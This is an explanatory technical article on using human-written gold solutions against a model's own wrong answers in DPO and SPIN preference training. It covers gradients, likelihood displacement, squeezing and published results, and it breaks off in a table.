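# Human-written gold solutions as the chosen response in preference pairs: distribution mismatch and its effects

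## Preference pairs and where the chosen solution comes from

Preference training adjusts a language model using preference pairs. Each pair consists of a problem and two answers, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In the original form of the method, people read the two answers and mark the better one. In mathematics and programming, a computer can label the answers by comparing a final answer with the known one or running a program against test cases.

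The rejected answer in such a pair is usually the model's own wrong attempt. A natural choice for the chosen answer is the gold solution, a human-written reference solution that many datasets include. If the model can solve the problem, its own correct solution is another option.

### One problem, three answers

One problem in MATH, a dataset of competition problems with worked solutions, concerns the distance between the points (0, 15) and (8, 0). Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, print the dataset's solution next to one by OpenAI's model GPT-4. Condensed, and with a plausible wrong answer added, the candidates look like this:

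- *Textbook solution.* By the distance formula, $\sqrt{(8-0)^2+(0-15)^2}=\sqrt{64+225}=17$.
- *Step-by-step solution.* The Pythagorean theorem gives the distance between two points as $d=\sqrt{(x_2-x_1)^2+(y_2-y_1)^2}$. The differences are 8 and −15. Their squares are 64 and 225. The sum is 289, and its square root is 17. The distance is 17.
- *Incorrect sample.* The Pythagorean theorem relates the distance to the differences between the coordinates. The differences are 8 and −15. Their squares are 64 and 225. Subtracting gives 161, and its square root is about 12.7. The distance is about 12.7.

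Either correct solution can serve as the chosen answer against the incorrect sample. The step-by-step solution shares most of its text with the incorrect one and diverges at the subtraction. The textbook solution differs from the incorrect one throughout, in wording and layout as well as arithmetic. The difference in length is typical. On MATH's algebra problems, Ren and colleagues counted an average of 162 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the human solutions and 327 in GPT-4's.

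### How probable a solution is

The model being trained is called the policy when one treats it as a probability distribution over answers to a problem. It produces an answer token by token, so the probability of the whole answer is a product of token probabilities, and the logarithm of that product is a sum. For a problem $x$ and an answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the log-likelihood is

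$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

A more negative value means a less probable answer. Text is on-policy if it was sampled from the current policy, and off-policy if it came from a person, another model or an older version of the same model. A model's own samples therefore become slightly off-policy as training changes the policy, so some methods draw new ones between rounds.

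Correct solutions can differ greatly in log-likelihood. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao et al., 2024) measured this for Baichuan2-33B on MATH. The dataset's solutions averaged −1.43 per token and the model's own better samples averaged −0.36, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 24% and 70%. Human solutions are shorter, which raises their total log-likelihood, but at these rates a human solution would have to be about a quarter as long as the model's to match its total.

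### The DPO loss

Much of the evidence on the choice of solution comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO trains on the pairs directly, without first fitting a separate model to score answers. Write $g_\theta(y)$ for the gain of an answer $y$, its log-likelihood under the policy minus its log-likelihood under the reference model:

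$$g_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

DPO then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(y_w)-g_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y_w$ the chosen ("winning") answer and $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") one. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs. The policy $\pi_\theta$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy used to measure how much the policy changes in training. The constant $\beta$, often 0.1, sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

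The expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin, which is $\beta$ times the difference between the chosen answer's gain in log-likelihood over the reference model and the rejected answer's gain. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2\approx 0.69$ for every pair, however improbable its chosen answer. Suppose training then raises the chosen answer's log-likelihood by 5 and lowers the rejected answer's by 15. With $\beta=0.1$, the margin is 2 and the loss is about 0.13. The margin and loss would be the same if the chosen answer's log-likelihood fell by 5 and the rejected answer's fell by 25. Which outcome occurs depends on the gradient. A fall in the chosen answer's probability while the margin grows is called likelihood displacement.

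DPO's assumptions fit mathematics poorly. Its derivation uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the better answer wins a comparison only with some probability, as it does when people judge. An answer checker, however, gives the same verdict every time. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that a preference that holds with certainty implies an infinite difference in reward. The ideal policy then gives the rejected answer probability zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. Correct and incorrect solutions often share many tokens, as in the distance problem, so pushing the incorrect one's probability toward zero can damage the correct one.

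The standard recipe of Rafailov and colleagues also assumes that both answers in a pair are samples from the reference model. If the pairs came from a model that is no longer available, they advise first using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given texts token by token, on the preferred answers. The resulting model then serves as the reference model, which reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the data. A recent overview, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), still lists this mismatch among the factors that can significantly affect DPO's performance. When a gold solution is paired with the model's own incorrect answer, only the gold solution introduces the mismatch.

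### Four sources of a chosen answer

Using the dataset's gold solution as the chosen response is the simplest option. Yan and colleagues say that pairing it with a wrong answer from the model is common in industry.

A stronger model can also write the chosen answer. In *Self-Explore*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 find the first wrong step in a smaller model's attempt and continue correctly from there, then used the continuation as the chosen text.

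The chosen response can be a verified self-sample, a solution that the policy generated and that passed an answer check or test cases. In their main experiments, Hwang and colleagues drew 100 solutions per problem and kept those with the right final answer, without checking the reasoning. They argue that a correct numerical answer is good evidence for the steps before it because it is hard to reach by luck. Multiple-choice answers are easier to guess, and when Ren and colleagues read the "correct" samples for a multiple-choice dataset, they found many that did not rest on sound reasoning.

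Finally, the model can rewrite a human solution. It receives the problem and the gold solution, then writes out the argument in its own style, filling in steps. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) build their training data this way in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO*, use a similar method that needs less human input. They show the model only the correct final answer and have it explain how to get there, which yields an answer-conditioned explanation.

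Gold solutions are appealing because they contain a full argument and are correct, or at least more reliably so than anything a small model produces. A dataset that includes them has one for every problem, and using them takes no sampling. They also exist for proofs, which have no final number to check. Mendes and colleagues, for example, collected 669 olympiad proof problems with solutions by a coach of the US team. But new solutions are expensive to commission, and the same paper cites a price of more than $1,000 per expert solution.

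### When the model has no correct sample

The strongest reason for using an outside solution is that on hard problems there may be nothing else. If the policy solves a problem in a fraction $p$ of its attempts, then $N$ independent samples contain no correct one with probability $(1-p)^N$. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, draw 30 samples per problem. At a success rate of 1%,

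$$(1-0.01)^{30}\approx 0.74,$$

so about 74% of such problems yield no correct sample and hence no pair. The complement, 26%, is pass@30, the chance that at least one of 30 samples is correct. More sampling helps slowly. With 100 samples the failure rate is still 37%, and it takes about 300 to bring it down to 5%. At a success rate of 0.1%, 30 samples fail 97% of the time.

Real datasets contain many such problems. Hwang and colleagues trained three 7-billion-parameter models on human solutions to the 7,500 MATH training problems, then sampled 100 solutions per problem from each model. Depending on the model, between 18% and 27% of the problems (roughly 1,300 to 2,000) had no correct solution among the samples. On GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems, the share was between 1% and 7%.

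Newer models can solve more problems, but some remain out of reach. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, found that Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, failed all 64 attempts on 147 of 2,000 competition problems. After 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning on the full set, it still failed all eight attempts on more than three quarters of the 147. Whether a problem counts as unsolvable depends on the number of attempts, though, and in fresh samples the model solved about 2% of the 147 within eight attempts even before this training. Reinforcement learning gets stuck on these problems for much the same reason as preference training. *Selective Off-Policy Reference Tuning with Plan Guidance* (2026) explains that a method that compares sampled answers with one another has nothing to compare when all of them are wrong.

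Easy problems can also fail to produce a pair, since a model that always succeeds supplies no rejected answer. Losing them does little harm, but dropping the unsolved problems tilts the training set toward what the model can already do. Pang and colleagues add the gold solution to the set of correct answers so that the set is never empty. However, if human solutions stand alone only where the model fails, they are concentrated on the hardest problems, and comparing them with self-samples mixes the source of the text with the difficulty of the problem.

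### What the comparison is about

A controlled comparison uses problems that have both a correct human-written solution and a correct model-generated one. The rejected answer stays the same, and only the chosen solution changes. The comparison then measures which choice makes the model better at problems it has not seen.

Correctness cannot explain a difference in that setting, which leaves probability under the policy, style and completeness, and these tend to vary together. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) observes that people usually write up a solution after solving the problem, and often put conclusions before the supporting steps, whereas model solutions show the steps as they emerge. Mendes and colleagues add that human solutions skip steps that a reader can fill in but a model may need, and contain none of the backtracking found in the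 long outputs of reasoning models.

A solution's wording can matter independently of its content, at least under SFT. Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase its own algebra solutions, which kept the content the same but raised the perplexity under the smaller model Mistral-7B from 2.1 to 4.7. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-likelihood per token, so higher values mean less probable text. Mistral-7B solved 30% of the test problems after SFT on the original solutions and 23% after SFT on the paraphrases.

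A solution that is probable under the model may not always be the better choice. Zhou and colleagues argue that a training example improves the model appreciably only if the model already gives it a reasonable probability. But they also argue that a model has to move beyond its current distribution to solve problems it cannot yet solve. A solution the model would have written anyway adds little new information, and a human solution to a hard problem may contain an idea the model lacks.

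### The rejected answer is a separate choice

The rejected answer can also be on-policy or off-policy, and if an experiment changes both answers at once, we can't tell which change mattered. Yan and colleagues varied them independently. For on-policy pairs, Baichuan2-33B wrote eight solutions to each MATH problem and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst. Off-policy chosen answers were the dataset's solutions, and off-policy rejected answers came from a weaker model, Qwen-7B. GPT-4 then graded the trained models on MATH and on SuperCLUE-Math, a second test that was not used in training. The table gives the share of answers that received full marks.

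| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | MATH | SuperCLUE-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before DPO) | (before DPO) | 25.7% | 79.5% |
| Self-sample | Self-sample | 29.9% | 80.2% |
| Gold solution | Self-sample | 29.2% | 72.2% |
| Self-sample | Qwen-7B | 28.2% | 74.8% |
| Gold solution | Qwen-7B | 28.6% | 80.2% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that any off-policy text in the pairs weakens DPO, but the results for this model support a narrower claim. The MATH scores after training are within two points of each other, and chance alone moves a score by about one point on this 2,000-problem test. On SuperCLUE-Math, using the gold solution lowered the score by eight points when the rejected answer was the model's own, but raised it by five when the rejected answer came from Qwen-7B. The two poor results came from pairs that set the model's own text against someone else's, which suggests that the contrast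 within a pair matters as well as the source of the chosen answer. The 13-billion-parameter version of Baichuan2 did not show this pattern. On SuperCLUE-Math, it did worse with gold solutions against either kind of rejected answer. However, it trained on the larger model's samples, so none of its pairs were strictly on-policy.

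## What the training loss does with an unlikely chosen solution

Every pair starts with the same DPO loss, so any difference between training on a gold solution and training on a self-sample has to come from the gradient.

### The DPO gradient

Write $m$ for the margin of one pair, so that its loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$. The derivative of this loss with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, and the chain rule gives

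$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

Each training step pushes the chosen answer's log-likelihood up and the rejected answer's down, both with weight $\beta\sigma(-m)$. The frozen reference model affects the step only through $m$. At the start of training $m=0$, so with $\beta=0.1$ the weight is 0.05 for every pair. When the margin $m$ reaches 3.5, the weight is about 0.003, or 6% of its initial value. The weight depends on how much the gap between the two log-likelihoods has changed since training began, not on how probable either answer is.

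Both pushes act on the same parameters, so they can interfere. For a small step with learning rate $\eta$ on a single pair, the chosen answer's log-likelihood changes by approximately

$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\Big[\|\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w)\|^2-\big\langle\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w),\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big\rangle\Big].$$

The chosen answer loses probability if the inner product of the two answers' gradients exceeds the squared length of the chosen answer's gradient. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient to be longer.

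### Unlikely tokens get the largest push

At each position, the model computes a number called a logit for every possible token, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The gradient of a token's log-probability is $1-p$ with respect to its own logit, where $p$ is the token's probability, and $-q$ with respect to the logit of any other token with probability $q$. The gradient on the token's own logit is therefore 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01, and 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derive that DPO multiplies this same gradient vector by the pair's weight.

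The difference adds up over a whole solution. For example, a 160-token gold solution in which 40 tokens have probability 0.01 and the rest have probability 0.9 has a log-likelihood of about −1.2 per token, close to the −1.43 that Yan and colleagues measured for MATH's solutions. Summing $1-p$ over its tokens gives $40\times0.99+120\times0.1\approx52$. A 320-token self-sample with only four tokens at 0.01 and the rest at 0.9 gives $4\times0.99+316\times0.1\approx36$. The gold solution has the larger total despite being half as long, and about three quarters of that total comes from its 40 unlikely tokens. The sum is only a rough guide to the gradient on the parameters, because the contributions from different tokens can reinforce or cancel one another.

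Unlikely tokens dominate the update, but the gradient for one token with respect to the logits has a norm of at most $\sqrt2$. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* describes the gradient as growing in proportion to $1/\pi$, which would make it explode for improbable text. This is true of the derivative with respect to the probability itself, but the softmax cancels the $1/\pi$ factor in the gradient on the logits.

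The effect on the margin is larger than the effect on the gradient. A small gradient step on the logits raises a token's log-probability in proportion to the squared length of the gradient, which is at least 0.98 for the token with probability 0.01 and at most 0.02 for the token with probability 0.9. The unlikely token's log-probability therefore rises at least about 50 times as fast. It can also rise further. Raising a token's probability from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.1 to the log-likelihood, while raising it from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.7.

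In DPO, most of a gold pair's margin can thus come from the gold solution's unlikely tokens. Some of these tokens may express the idea that the model lacks. Others are unlikely because of wording or layout, such as the opening "By the distance formula" where the model would have started with the Pythagorean theorem. The same increase in log-probability lowers the loss equally for both kinds of token.

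### A low loss with the order unchanged

Suppose one pair has a gold solution that starts at a log-likelihood of −300 and an incorrect sample from the model at −60. In a second pair, the chosen answer is a verified sample from the model at −62. With $\beta=0.1$, training might change these log-likelihoods as follows.

| | Gold solution chosen | Self-sample chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | −300 → −270 | −62 → −52 |
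| Rejected answer | −60 → −65 | −60 → −85 |
| Margin | 0.1 × (30 + 5) = 3.5 | 0.1 × (10 + 25) = 3.5 |
| Loss | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Chosen minus rejected, at the end | −205 | +33 |

The two pairs have identical losses. In the self-sample pair, the correct solution is now ahead by 33 nats (units of natural logarithm). In the gold pair, the incorrect solution is still ahead by 205 nats, which makes it about $10^{89}$ times as probable as the gold one. The gold solution did become ten trillion times more probable, but its probability was only $10^{-130}$ to begin with.

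*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) gives the exact condition for a reversal. If the rejected answer leads by $c$ in log-likelihood under the reference model, the policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if the loss on it is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. The self-sample pair has $c=2$, so its loss only has to fall from the initial 0.69 to 0.60. For the gold pair, where $c=240$, the loss must fall to about $4\times10^{-11}$. As the loss falls that far, the weight on the pair shrinks by a factor of more than ten billion, so in practice the order never changes.

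This can happen without large leads. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on a dataset of human preferences between chat responses. When validation loss was lowest, the trained model correctly ranked fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mainly because training widened the gap between the two responses in pairs that were already ranked correctly.

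A model can learn to solve a problem without becoming likely to write the solution in a coach's words, so a wrong order is not always a failure. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In the example, the drop in the rejected answer's probability is more worrying. For the same reduction in loss, the incorrect text became about 150 times less probable in the gold pair and about 70 billion times less probable in the other.

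Zhou and colleagues reported "deceptively low loss" when they ran DPO with human solutions as the chosen answers. They attribute it to the gold solution's low starting probability, saying that even a minor increase is enough for the pair to count as correctly classified. That explanation is incomplete, because DPO measures each answer's change from its own starting log-probability, so a rise of 30 nats adds the same margin from −300 as from −62. The starting probability matters because such a rise is much easier to obtain from −300, where many tokens receive a strong gradient and their probabilities have plenty of room to increase.

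### Does an improbable solution teach less?

Zhou and colleagues also offer a more general argument, which applies beyond DPO. Let $J$ be the probability that the policy solves a problem, and suppose a training step raises the log-likelihood of one correct solution $\bar y$. To first order, $J$ changes in proportion to

$$\underbrace{\pi(\bar y)\,\|\nabla\log\pi(\bar y)\|^2}_{\text{the solution itself}}+\underbrace{\sum_{y\neq\bar y,\ y\text{ correct}}\pi(y)\,\big\langle\nabla\log\pi(y),\nabla\log\pi(\bar y)\big\rangle}_{\text{cross terms: other correct solutions}}.$$

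The full version also sums over other problems. The solution's own contribution contains the factor $\pi(\bar y)$, so it shrinks as the solution becomes less probable. Zhou and colleagues argue that the cross terms are negligible because gradients in a space of billions of dimensions are nearly orthogonal unless the texts are very similar. If they are right, training on an improbable solution would do little to improve accuracy, even though the solution is correct.

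Their Lemma 1 is meant to support the step about the cross terms. It treats the policy as a softmax over a finite list of solutions, each with its own logit, and assumes that the gradients of these logits are orthogonal and have the same squared length $C$. Under these assumptions the inner product for two different solutions $i$ and $j$ is

$$C\,\Big(\sum_l\pi_l^2-\pi_i-\pi_j\Big).$$

The lemma is correct that this quantity decreases in $\pi_j$ when $\pi_j<\tfrac12$, so it rises as solution $j$ becomes less probable. Zhou and colleagues describe the opposite. As $\pi_j$ approaches 0, the quantity tends to $C(\sum_l\pi_l^2-\pi_i)$, which is usually not zero.

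Suppose the policy gives an incorrect answer with probability 0.9, a correct one with probability 0.1, and a gold solution with probability close to 0. Training on the gold solution changes $J$ at a rate of $0.1\times(0.82-0.1)\,C=0.072\,C$, all of which comes from the cross term. Raising the gold solution lowers the other logits in proportion to their probabilities, so the incorrect answer's logit falls the most and the other correct answer gains probability. If the dominant answer is correct instead, the same step changes $J$ by $-0.072\,C$. Even in the lemma's setting, then, training on an improbable solution can noticeably raise or lower accuracy.

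Real models are even further from the assumptions. *Future Policy Approximation* compared the updates from correct and incorrect solutions and found them much more directly opposed on MATH than on film reviews or chat data. DPO-style training raises the likelihood of one answer and lowers that of the other, so opposed updates mean that the log-likelihood gradients of the two answers are closely aligned. They are aligned because the solutions share so many tokens.

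Another difficulty is that the first term is negligible for self-samples too. A self-sample with a log-probability of −62 has a probability of about $10^{-27}$, which is far larger than the gold solution's $10^{-130}$ but still makes the term negligible. If the cross terms were also negligible, the model could not learn from any long solution.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. How much a training solution helps depends on how well its gradient aligns with those of the correct solutions that the policy already produces with appreciable total probability. A solution sampled from the policy resembles those solutions by construction, but a terse human one may not. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the more probable solutions mostly gave better results, which fits this version, but Lemma 1 does not explain why.

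### Gradient decay

In *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) apply DPO to single reasoning steps instead of whole solutions, and they take the correct step from the model's own samples. They say that steps written by people or by GPT-4 are hard for the policy to learn because of "gradient decay". This seems to contradict the dominance of unlikely tokens, but whether it does depends on which gradient decays, and the main text does not specify that.

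If they mean the gradient of the probability itself, the two claims agree. The derivative of a token's probability with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.01 for a token at 0.01 and 0.09 for one at 0.9. So the unlikely token has the larger gradient in log-probability but the smaller one in probability. Its log-likelihood rises quickly, which lowers the loss, while the chance of sampling it barely changes.

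At the start of training, the DPO weight $\beta\sigma(-m)$ is the same for every pair, and the log-likelihood gradient it multiplies tends to be larger for an improbable chosen answer. The claim that such an answer starts with a smaller DPO gradient is therefore false. The claim does hold if it refers to the course of training, because the weight decays as the margin $m$ grows, and a chosen answer full of unlikely tokens can build up a margin early.

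### Where the probability goes

When training makes the incorrect answer less probable, some other answer must become more probable, but the loss does not determine which one. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with three possible answers and one preference pair.

| | $y_1$ (chosen) | $y_2$ (rejected) | $y_3$ (not in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
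| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimizes the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Policy from PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives the chosen answer $y_1$ probability $a$ and the rejected answer $y_2$ probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$. The loss reaches its minimum whenever $b=0$, however small $a$ is, so a policy can reach this minimum while putting 0.9 on $y_3$, an answer nobody has judged. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, rules out $y_3$ because it samples answers from the policy and penalizes departures from the reference model on those samples.

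The counterexample shows only what the loss permits, which may differ from what training produces. If each answer had an independent logit, DPO would raise the logit of the chosen answer $y_1$, lower that of $y_2$ and leave that of $y_3$ unchanged, so $y_1$ would become more probable. Probability moves to unseen answers because answers share parameters. Xu and colleagues observed this in a small neural network with eight prompts and eight responses, where DPO raised the probability of one response outside the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23.

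### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and traced it to similarity between the chosen and rejected answers. They produced it with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained the model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

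A language model computes a vector, called the hidden embedding, from the text so far. A token's logit is the inner product of this embedding and the token's own vector. Training on the pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction removes much of what the two words have in common, and the remaining direction can align better with "Yes" than with "No".

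For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a score from the hidden embeddings. Let $S_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the chosen answer, and $S_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\text{CHES}=\langle S_w,S_l\rangle-\|S_w\|^2.$$

It has the same form as the condition under which a single-pair gradient step lowers the chosen answer's likelihood, but with embeddings in place of gradients. To test it, the researchers trained models on subsets of 512 chat pairs with different scores. The chosen answers' log-likelihood fell more on subsets with higher scores and rose on the lowest-scoring subsets.

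A verified self-sample and an incorrect sample that diverge at one subtraction are the kind of pair to worry about. A gold solution seems safer because its wording is different, but it is also shorter, which can raise the score. Hidden embeddings of different answers nearly always have positive inner products, so a longer rejected answer adds positive terms to the score. For example, the chosen answer might have 162 tokens and the rejected one 327, the averages that Ren and colleagues counted for human and GPT-4 solutions respectively. If every inner product within the chosen answer were 1 and every one between the answers were $s$, the score would be $162\times(327s-162)$, which is positive when $s$ exceeds about 0.5. If the answers were equally long, the score would be positive only when $s$ exceeded 1.

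Razin and colleagues also compared on-policy and outside data, though for refusals of unsafe requests. Training with DPO on pairs sampled from Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself, over 70% of which contained two refusals, cut the model's refusal rate from 74% to 33%. When the pairs came from a "gold" set of responses written by other models and labelled by people, the chosen responses gained probability and the refusal rate did not drop. So text from outside the policy does not cause displacement by itself. But both responses in each gold pair came from outside the model, so the result is weaker evidence about pairing a human solution with the model's own mistake.

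### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland instead attribute the fall to what happens when training pushes down a token that is already unlikely. Lowering a token's log-probability lowers its logit and raises the others in proportion to their own probabilities. If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the result of one step of size 1 on the logits depends heavily on which token training pushes down.

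| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| After pushing down C | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.002 |
| After pushing down A | 0.882 | 0.107 | 0.011 |

Pushing down the rare token C halves the probability of B, which was not in the pair, and concentrates probability on A. Pushing down the common token A has a mild effect and raises the probability of both B and C. Ren and Sutherland call the concentration on the most probable token the squeezing effect. In their DPO runs on chat data, every response they tracked became less probable, including the chosen answer and paraphrases of it. To find where the probability had gone, they tracked the model's most probable token at each position of the chosen answer. The log-likelihood of that sequence rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs.

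*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as one phenomenon, but they produce the same symptom under different conditions. Displacement, as Razin and colleagues describe it, requires the chosen answer to be similar to the rejected one, while squeezing requires the rejected answer to be improbable.

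### When only the chosen answer is improbable

Ren and Sutherland's account of off-policy DPO assumes that both answers have low probability under the model. When a gold solution is paired with the model's own mistake, only the gold solution fits that assumption. The rejected answer consists mostly of high-probability tokens, so pushing it down resembles the mild case in the table, at least at first. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, likewise attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that already have low probability under the model.

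Early in training, the gradients also make the gold solution's probability more likely to rise than fall. On pairs of self-samples from MATH, *Future Policy Approximation* found that incorrect solutions consistently had larger gradients than correct ones, which lowers the correct solution's probability when the two gradients are closely aligned. A gold solution's unlikely tokens should make its gradient larger, and its different wording should weaken the alignment, so a fall is less likely.

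One argument that the chosen answer's probability must fall applies to gold solutions only if SFT has first made the reference model write like the dataset. As *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarizes it, the chosen answer's average gain over the reference model is tied to the negative of a KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. A KL divergence is never negative, so the gain cannot be positive. This identity holds for an average over samples from the reference model, and gold solutions otherwise don't resemble such samples.

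The protection weakens as training continues. Every step makes the rejected answer less probable, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds that squeezing grows stronger in the later stages of DPO for this reason. A gold solution is then more vulnerable than a self-sample, because squeezing takes probability from tokens that aren't the model's first choice, and a gold solution has more of them. An NLL term can keep the gold solution's probability from falling, but its gradient is largest on the same unlikely tokens.

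## Self-play fine-tuning: every chosen answer from the dataset, every rejected answer from the model

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) trains only on pairs in which the chosen answer comes from a dataset and the rejected answer comes from the model itself. No person or answer checker compares the two answers. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) proposed the method in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* as a way to get more out of an SFT dataset without collecting new labels.

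### The procedure

SPIN starts from a model that has already been through SFT on a dataset of prompts and answers. Each iteration has four steps:

1. The current model $\pi_t$ writes an answer $y'$ to each prompt $x$.
2. Each $y'$ becomes the rejected answer in a pair whose chosen answer is the dataset's answer $y$.
3. A copy of the model trains on these pairs, with $\pi_t$ frozen as the reference model.
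4. The trained copy becomes $\pi_{t+1}$ and writes the rejected answers for the next iteration.

The loss in step 3 is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\Big(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\Big)\Big],\qquad \ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z}).$$

The expression inside $\ell$ is the DPO margin with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$, so each iteration amounts to a round of DPO. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), a toolkit for training language models, implements SPIN this way and replaces the reference model at the end of every iteration.

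The name comes from the derivation, which sets up a game between two versions of one model. The newer version's goal is to distinguish the dataset's answers from the older version's, and the older version's goal is to produce answers that pass for the dataset's.

### Where training stops

In theory, SPIN stops when the model's answers follow the same distribution as the dataset's. The two answers in a pair are then interchangeable, so the margin averages zero under any policy. Because $\ell$ is convex, the average loss can't fall below $\ell(0)=\log 2$, which is already the loss at the start of the iteration. If the distributions differ, Chen and colleagues prove that training can lower the loss for a suitable $\lambda$.

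They also derive the policy that minimizes the loss within one iteration. With $p_{\text{data}}$ for the dataset's distribution, it is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

Suppose 60% of the dataset's solutions open with a formula and 50% of the model's do. With $\lambda=1$, the minimizer matches the dataset's 60%. With $\lambda=0.1$, which Chen and colleagues used for most of their training, the ratio of the dataset's frequency to the model's is raised to the tenth power, and the share rises to 98%. With $\lambda=5$, their setting for the last iteration, the share rises only to 52%. Two passes over the data are unlikely to reach the minimizer, but a small $\lambda$ still rewards exaggerating features that are more common in the dataset than in the model's solutions.

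### The results, and who wrote the answers

Chen and colleagues started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, which is the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B after SFT on the chat dataset UltraChat200k. They took 50,000 prompts from the same dataset and ran four iterations. From the second iteration on, they also kept the previous iteration's samples as rejected answers. They evaluated the models on six benchmarks, including GSM8K.

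| | GSM8K | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.8% | 58.1% |
| SPIN, iteration 0 | 35.1% | 60.8% |
| SPIN, iteration 1 | 35.8% | 62.1% |
| SPIN, iteration 2 | 38.1% | 63.0% |
| SPIN, iteration 3 | 39.0% | 63.2% |
| One more epoch of SFT instead | 25.9% | 57.2% |
| DPO on 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4 instead | 33.4% | 61.3% |

About two thirds of the gain on GSM8K came in the first iteration. Chen and colleagues describe the data as human-annotated, but the chosen answers came from UltraChat, whose creators generated its dialogues with OpenAI's Turbo models. The gain is therefore not strong evidence for using human-written answers as the chosen ones.

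The mismatch was also unusually small because SFT on this dataset had already raised the starting model's probability of giving the answers that SPIN later labeled as chosen. Rafailov and colleagues recommend this preparation for off-policy pairs. The experiment therefore shows that DPO can work with another model's chat answers after SFT on them. It is much weaker evidence about terse human solutions to mathematics problems, which the training data did not focus on.

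### Recognizing the author instead of the mathematics

In a SPIN pair, "chosen" means the same thing as "written by the dataset's author". The formula for the minimizer shows what a model learns from such labels. Under that policy, an answer's contribution to the margin equals, up to a constant,

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}.$$

This is the logarithm of how many times more likely the dataset's author is to write the answer than the model is. Correctness counts only to the extent that the author is right more often than the model.

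For example, suppose that 98% of the dataset's solutions are correct and 50% of the model's are. Suppose also that a terse layout appears in 90% of the dataset's solutions and 1% of the model's, regardless of whether they are correct. The formula then gives these scores, in nats:

| | Dataset's layout | Model's layout |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Incorrect | +1.3 | −5.5 |

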